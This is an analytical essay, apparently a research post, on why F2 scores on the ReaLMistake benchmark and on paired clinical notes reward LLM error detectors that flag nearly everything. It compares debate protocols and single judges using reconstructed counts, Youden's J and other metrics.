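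The theory also concerns the overall error rate rather than F2. A judge that minimises its error rate flags a response that is more likely than not to contain an error, whereas the probability threshold that maximises F2 is never above 20%. A proof that debate lowers the error rate would therefore not show that it raises F2.

### Other evidence on debate

Earlier research on debate is mixed. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues found that models tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped a weaker model judge stronger models' answers in some settings.

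These results are compatible with the poor scores of competitive debate on ReaLMistake, because the judge's position relative to the debaters is different. A weak judge can learn from debaters that know more than it does. In Chen and colleagues' main tests, the judge is one of the debaters and has already given its own verdict on the same response, so it has less to learn and can still be misled.

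Several studies that benchmarked debate as a way to answer questions were less favourable to it. Chen and colleagues cite work by Smit, Wang, Zhang, Yang and their colleagues as evidence that debate often fails to beat a single model, despite using much more compute. Debate compares even less well when the single model can use a similar amount of compute for self-consistency.

Chen and colleagues also ran their three protocols on such tasks, with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored mathematics by the share of correct answers, so these figures are not comparable with F2. On grade-school problems, collaborative debate scored 90.0% to 90.6%, slightly below Qwen alone at 90.4% to 91.4%. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, collaborative debate solved 20.0% with the largest budget, compared with 13.3% for Qwen alone, a difference of two problems. With smaller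 budgets, Qwen alone did better.

The result on safety was much clearer. Harmful requests succeeded against the single models in 10% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and budget, but against collaborative debate in at most 0.3%. Consensus-seeking debate did no better than the single models, at 20% to 23%, and competitive debate ranged from 7% to 30%. This comparison does not separate the effect of the debate from that of the instructions, because a prompt that tells models to check requirements and audit themselves could make them refuse more often even without a partner.

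## Does a higher F2 mean a better detector?

F2 rises when a detector gets better at telling erroneous responses from correct ones, but it can also rise when the detector just flags more responses. On ReaLMistake, a rule that flags every response has a higher average F2 than every system Chen and colleagues tested.

### Flagging everything

The always-flag baseline is the score of that rule. It catches every error, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the base rate π. Putting these values into the formula for F2 gives

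F2 = 5π / (4π + 1).

On GPT-4's responses, the baseline's F2 is 89.1% for problem generation, 89.4% for fact verification and 89.1% for answerability, an average of 89.2%. The best average in Chen and colleagues' single run at temperature 0 is 86.3%, and their best average over ten runs is 83.5%. Some systems beat the baseline on problem generation, by up to 1.4 points. On answerability, the best system scores 83.3%, which is 5.8 points below the baseline.

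The human experts' average F2 is 89.4%, no better than the baseline of flagging every response. Their published rates correspond to 35 responses per task, of which 22 contained an error, and flagging all 35 would also give 89.4%. But across all tasks, the experts caught about 58 of the 66 errors and wrongly flagged about 2 of the 39 correct responses, while the baseline would flag all 39.

Kamoi and colleagues compared their detectors with a weaker baseline, which flags responses at random at the base rate, π. Its precision and recall both equal π, so its F1 and F2 are about 62%. A rule that flags a random share q of the responses has an F2 of 5πq/(4π + q), which increases with q. Flagging every response gives an F2 27 points higher than the random baseline's.

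F1 has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The always-flag rule averages 76.8% on F1, and only two systems in Chen and colleagues' main table do better. Both combine Llama 3.1 70B with DeepSeek-R1, one through collaborative debate (78.0%) and the other through consensus-seeking debate (77.2%).

On Llama 2 70B's responses, four in five of which contain an error, flagging everything gives an average F2 of 95.4%, compared with 94.3% for the best debate. GPT-4o-mini came close to flagging everything on the mathematics problems. Its scores imply that it flagged 157 of the 160 responses, including 29 of the 32 correct ones. Its collaborative debate with Llama 3.1 has identical scores.

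### Recovering the verdicts from two scores

Chen and colleagues' main table gives F1 and F2 but no false-alarm rates. The two scores together reveal them. From the definitions, 2/F1 = 1/P + 1/R and 5/F2 = 1/P + 4/R, where P is precision and R is recall. Subtracting one from the other leaves

3/R = 5/F2 − 2/F1.

For GPT-4o-mini on the mathematics problems, F1 is 78.70% and F2 is 89.10%. The right-hand side is 3.070, so recall is 97.7%, or 85 of the 87 errors. With 85 errors caught, an F1 of 78.70% means the model must have flagged 129 responses, including 44 of the 53 correct ones. These counts reproduce both published scores to two decimal places.

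The same calculation works for the other systems. The debates in this table are between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

| System | Errors caught (of 87) | False alarms (of 53) | F2 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative debate | 87 | 48 | 90.1% | 0.09 |
| Always-flag baseline | 87 | 53 | 89.1% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 89.1% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 84.7% | 0.57 |
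| Competitive debate | 56 | 28 | 64.8% | 0.12 |

Youden's J is recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for any detector that flags erroneous and correct responses at the same rate, whatever that rate is. Chen and colleagues don't report the counts or J values given here, which are reconstructed from the published scores.

DeepSeek-R1 separates erroneous from correct responses far better than the other systems, but its F2 is 4.5 points lower than that of flagging every response. Collaborative debate has the highest F2, and it flags all but five responses.

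This result follows from how F2 weighs misses against false alarms. At an F2 of 89.1%, one miss lowers the score as much as 4.6 false alarms. A detector therefore beats the always-flag rule only if it passes more than 4.6 correct responses for every error it misses. DeepSeek-R1 passed 38 correct responses and missed 13 errors, or 2.9 correct responses per miss. Even the experts, who raised no false alarms on this task, passed only about 3.3 per miss. Collaborative debate beat the rule because it passed five correct responses and missed no errors.

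The differences between the low J values are well within sampling error. If the responses are a random sample of possible ones, the standard error of J is about 0.04 for collaborative debate, 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.09 for competitive debate and 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1. So the table does not show that competitive debate is better than collaborative debate at telling responses with errors from those without. It does show that the 25-point gap in their F2 is not evidence that collaborative debate is better. DeepSeek-R1's lead in J is far too large to be chance.

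Collaborative debate did detect something. If it had passed five responses at random, the chance that all five were correct would be about 0.7%.

On answerability, the F2 gap between the same two debates is even larger, with 83.3% for collaborative debate and 40.8% for competitive debate. Collaborative debate caught 78 of the 87 errors and raised 42 false alarms, while competitive debate caught 32 and raised 12. Their J values are 0.10 and 0.14, again too close to tell the two apart.

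Fact verification is less certain. The published scores fit 85 erroneous responses, where ReaLMistake has 88, so Chen and colleagues may have left three out. The always-flag average on their set would then be between 89.1% and 89.4%, depending on how many correct responses remained. If all 52 correct responses remained, the single judges have these totals over the three tasks:

| Single judge | Errors caught (of 259) | False alarms (of 158) | Average F2 | Youden's J |
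|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 228 | 121 | 82.2% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 226 | 117 | 81.7% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 190 | 51 | 74.1% | 0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-2603 | 138 | 59 | 55.0% | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 113 | 26 | 46.5% | 0.27 |

The two judges with the highest F2 have the lowest J, and Qwen 2.5 72B, which comes last on F2, comes second on J. The order of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Small on J could easily change in another sample, since the standard errors are 0.04 to 0.05. DeepSeek-R1 is clearly ahead of all three, and Qwen is probably ahead of GPT-4o-mini. Qwen misses more than half of the errors, so few teams would want it as their only safeguard. But its flags are more informative than those of GPT-4o-mini, which flags three quarters of the correct responses.

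### What speaks for collaborative debate

F1 scores also support Chen and colleagues' case for collaborative debate. In all six pairs of models, collaborative debate has a higher average F1 than competitive debate, by 2.7 to 44.5 points. F1 also rewards frequent flagging, but less strongly than F2 does.

The GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 pair provides better evidence because J agrees with F2. On the mathematics problems, collaborative debate caught 84 errors with 32 false alarms, and competitive debate caught 30 errors with 4 false alarms. The J values are 0.36 and 0.27, a difference of about one standard error. Over all three tasks, under the same assumption about fact verification, J is 0.25 for collaborative debate and 0.06 for competitive debate, a difference of more than three standard errors. With this pair, competitive debate lost most of the information that the models had at the start.

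Collaborative debate between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini also made the verdicts less discriminating. F2 rose from DeepSeek-R1's 74.1% to 82.1%, but J over the three tasks fell below the 0.41 that DeepSeek-R1 scores alone. The debate caught 33 more errors than DeepSeek-R1 and raised 46 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

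Collaboration also produced better arguments. Collaborative debaters named more of the errors that annotators had found than competitive debaters did. Chen and colleagues had an independent rater check the debaters' claims about responses on which the two models had disagreed. The share of claims that the rater found supported was largest for collaborative debaters, and the share it found contradicted was largest for competitive ones. This may help a person who reads the transcript and decides for herself, even if the judge's verdict is poor.

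The high F2 can be the right guide for a team that fears missed errors. On the mathematics problems, collaborative debate avoids DeepSeek-R1's 13 misses but raises 33 more false alarms. If one miss is worse than about 2.5 false alarms, the debate is the better choice on that set. But if a miss is worse than about 2.9 false alarms, checking every response by hand is also better than relying on DeepSeek-R1. A detector can save little work when 62% of responses contain an error.

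### The same detector at a different base rate

That conclusion changes when errors are rare. For a detector with recall R and false-alarm rate f,

F2 = 5πR / (4π + πR + (1 − π)f).

If 62% of responses contain errors, a detector that catches 90% of errors and flags 30% of correct responses has a precision of 83% and an F2 of 88.5%. If only 5% contain errors, the same detector's precision falls below 14% and its F2 to 42.5%, although its recall and false-alarm rate are unchanged. The table adds three systems from the mathematics problems, on the assumption that their recall and false-alarm rates would also stay the same.

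| System | F2 at 62% errors | F2 at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 30% false alarms | 88.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 84.7% | 41.6% |
| Collaborative debate | 90.1% | 22.5% |
| Always-flag baseline | 89.1% | 20.8% |

At a base rate of 62%, the 90/30 detector has a slightly lower F2 than flagging everything, but at 5% its F2 is twice as high. The ranking of DeepSeek-R1 and the debate also reverses as the base rate falls. Their F2 scores are equal at about 45%, and below that DeepSeek-R1 is ahead.

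An F2 from a benchmark built to contain many errors therefore predicts the F2 in use poorly, and two detectors may even rank differently in use. Anyone who knows a detector's recall and false positive rate can recalculate its F2 for another base rate of errors, but this assumes that the errors and correct responses in use resemble those in the benchmark.

### Clinical notes in pairs

Medical records can test whether the problem is specific to ReaLMistake. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each erroneous note has a correct counterpart that describes the same case and differs in one sentence. For example, the erroneous note gives *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection, and the correct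 note gives *Haemophilus influenzae*.

The models read the two versions of each note separately. Zhang and Beheshti counted a pair as solved only if the model flagged the erroneous note and passed the correct one, the same rule that Erfanian and colleagues applied to code in Delulu. Guessing either answer with equal probability solves 25% of pairs on average. Each model ran with two prompts, one neutral and one that told it to prefer "no error" when in doubt, and with two ways of sampling its output.

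Thirteen of the 15 models solved fewer than 25% of pairs on average. The exceptions were Qwen 3-32B, with 28.0%, and UltraMedical 70B, a medical model, with 25.7%. Many F1 scores still looked moderate. In 178 of the 240 runs, F1 was above 0.5 even though balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of correct notes passed) was 0.6 or lower.

The share of pairs a model solves can't exceed the share of correct notes it leaves unflagged. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the erroneous notes and 92.8% of the correct ones, so it could solve at most 7.2% of pairs, and it solved 4.6%. On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1, including Gemma 3-4B, solved the fewest pairs. Across all combinations of model and dataset, the share of notes flagged had a correlation of 0.85 with F1 and −0.49 with the share of pairs solved.

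The conflict was weaker on the other English set, where models with a higher F1 tended to solve more pairs (a correlation of 0.31) and two of the top three models were the same on both measures. On the remaining three sets, no model was in the top three on both measures.

Zhang and Beheshti do not report F2, but it would have made the problem worse. On a balanced set, their average rates give Gemma 3-4B an F1 of 66% and Qwen 3-32B an F1 of 64%. The F2 scores would be 80% and 67%, strongly favouring Gemma 3-4B, which flags almost everything.

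Flipping a coin for each note would solve 25% of pairs, but it would also get another 25% backwards, flagging the correct note and passing the erroneous one. On matched pairs, J equals the share of pairs solved minus the share reversed. MedGemma 27B solved 23.1% of pairs and had an average J of about 0.17, so it reversed only around 6%. It scored below chance on pairs because it usually gave both notes the same verdict, but when its verdicts differed, they were usually the right way round. "Below random" therefore describes only the models' paired scores, since 14 of the 15 have a positive average J, which means most told the notes apart better than chance, if only slightly.

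Zhang and Beheshti also compared each paired score with the product of recall and the share of correct notes passed, which is the score a model would get if its verdicts on the two notes were independent. The paired scores averaged 73% of that product and were below it for all 60 combinations of model and dataset. Some shortfall is expected because the two notes differ in only one sentence, so they share nearly everything that might prompt a model to flag them.

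The direction of a model's bias also varied with the dataset and the prompt. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. When the prompt told the models to be cautious, seven of the 15 went from flagging too often to flagging too rarely on at least one dataset. Under either prompt, at least 13 models stayed below 25%. So a threshold chosen on one dataset may be wrong for another.

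The sentences that models quoted as evidence bear on the argument from explanations. On the largest English set, when a model flagged both the erroneous note and its correct counterpart, it quoted the faulty sentence from the erroneous note 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. But in 38% of these pairs, it also quoted the corresponding sentence from the correct note as an error. A model can therefore pick out the right sentence without distinguishing the faulty version from the correct one. Chen and colleagues counted named errors only in erroneous responses, so their count leaves out objections to correct ones. Their check of whether claims were supported partly fills this gap.

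The study provides little evidence about the strongest current models. Its only proprietary model is GPT-5 mini, which Zhang and Beheshti ran on the largest English set, where it solved 42.3% of pairs and the best open model solved 24.3%. GPT-5 mini's F1 was 0.66, slightly below the 0.68 that a model gets by flagging every note. The study also used only deliberately inserted errors that replaced one statement with another, so the results do not cover omissions or natural mistakes.

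### Which measure should replace F2, if any?

Collot and colleagues recommend J, or balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and ranks detectors identically. They require a measure to take both classes into account and not to depend on the base rate or on which class is called positive. F-scores meet none of these requirements. If "correct" became the positive class on the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1's F1 would fall from 84.1% to 73.1%, and collaborative debate's from 78.4% to 17.2%.

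When someone uses a detector to compare two models, J also determines how much of the difference in their error rates appears in the results. If one model's error rate is 20 percentage points higher than the other's, the shares of responses that the detector flags will differ by J × 20 points. With the J values from the mathematics problems, that difference would be about 11 points with DeepSeek-R1 as the detector and about 2 points with collaborative debate, which sampling noise could easily hide.

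Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases of choosing a judge to rank models. Each case had three judges and five models with different rates of bad behaviour, and the best judge was the one that ranked the models most accurately. Choosing by balanced accuracy found that judge in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for the average of the two classes' F1 scores, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew recall and false-alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of its judges were worse than guessing, which is not typical of real judges. Theory also already favours J for ranking models, so the result is weaker evidence about detectors that must stop individual errors.

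J also implicitly weights misses against false alarms. On the mathematics problems, one extra miss lowers J by 1/87 and one extra false alarm lowers it by 1/53, so a miss counts as only about 0.6 of a false alarm. At a base rate of 5%, a miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. J is unaffected by the base rate only because this weighting changes with it. Collot and colleagues concede that a safety team may reasonably prefer very high recall, and they advise looking at the underlying counts in any case.

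The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between verdicts and labels, with each coded as 0 or 1. On the mathematics problems it is 0.57 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for collaborative debate and 0.11 for competitive debate. J, by contrast, is slightly higher for competitive debate than for collaborative debate. The two measures rank the debates differently because the coefficient is the geometric mean of J and a second difference, the share of errors among flagged responses minus their share among passed ones. This second difference is large for collaborative debate (0.64) because none of the five responses it passed contained an error.

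A developer who relies on passed responses being correct will value that property, though five responses are little evidence for it. The coefficient also depends on the base rate of errors. If 5% of responses contained errors and the detectors' own rates stayed the same, it would fall to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.07 for collaborative debate.

Paired accuracy is the hardest measure to inflate, but it requires a correct version of each erroneous response, which ReaLMistake does not have. Annotators could write corrected versions, but a detector might respond to signs of the editing. The clinical results show that paired accuracy is also lower when a detector flags very often or very rarely, even if its underlying ability is the same.

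Comparing recall at a fixed false-alarm rate controls for how readily each detector flags responses. A team might allow false alarms on 10% of correct responses, set each detector's threshold to reach that level, and compare how many errors each one catches. This requires a graded score from each detector, because a yes/no verdict gives only one combination of recall and false-alarm rate.

We can still make a rough comparison by adding random flags to the detector that flags less. Suppose we keep DeepSeek-R1's flags on the mathematics problems and randomly flag some of the responses it passed until there are 48 false alarms, as many as collaborative debate raised. DeepSeek-R1 with these added flags would catch 85.3 of the 87 errors on average, while collaborative debate caught all 87. With 28 false alarms, as many as competitive debate raised, it would catch 78.4 on average, while competitive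 debate caught 56. By this measure, collaborative debate is slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 at very high recall, and competitive debate is much worse.

The most direct way to judge whether a detector is useful is to assign penalties to misses and false alarms. If a false alarm counts as 1 point and a miss as 4, the totals on the mathematics problems are 48 for collaborative debate, 52 for GPT-4o-mini, 53 for flagging everything, 67 for DeepSeek-R1 and 152 for competitive debate. In 1,000 responses with 5% errors, the same penalties give about 300 for DeepSeek-R1 and 860 for collaborative debate. Accepting every response unchecked would give only 200, so neither detector is worth running under those penalties. If a miss counted as 10 points, DeepSeek-R1 would do better than accepting everything, with about 340 points against 500. However, someone has to set the penalties, and a benchmark's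 builders rarely know how much an error will harm its users.

F-scores are still useful in some cases. They can be calculated without a count of correct items, which sometimes doesn't exist. A detector that lists separate errors in a summary, as in FINAL, could raise any number of false alarms, so it has no false-alarm rate and no J. Precision also matters to people who review flags, and J doesn't measure it. If 5% of items had errors, DeepSeek-R1's J would still be 0.57, but about six in seven of its flags would be false alarms. Zhang and Beheshti also point out that F1 leaves little room for distortion when detectors are very accurate, at around 90% balanced accuracy, but the single judges in Chen and colleagues' comparison are at 56% to 71%.

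This defence does not apply to ReaLMistake, where each verdict covers a whole response and the number of correct responses is known. All of these measures except paired accuracy and recall at a fixed false-alarm rate can be calculated from the same four counts. A paper that reports those counts beside its F2, with the score for flagging everything, lets readers apply their own base rate and decide how much each kind of error matters. Two detectors that judge the same 140 responses share much of their sampling error, and readers can estimate how much only if papers also publish the verdict on each response.
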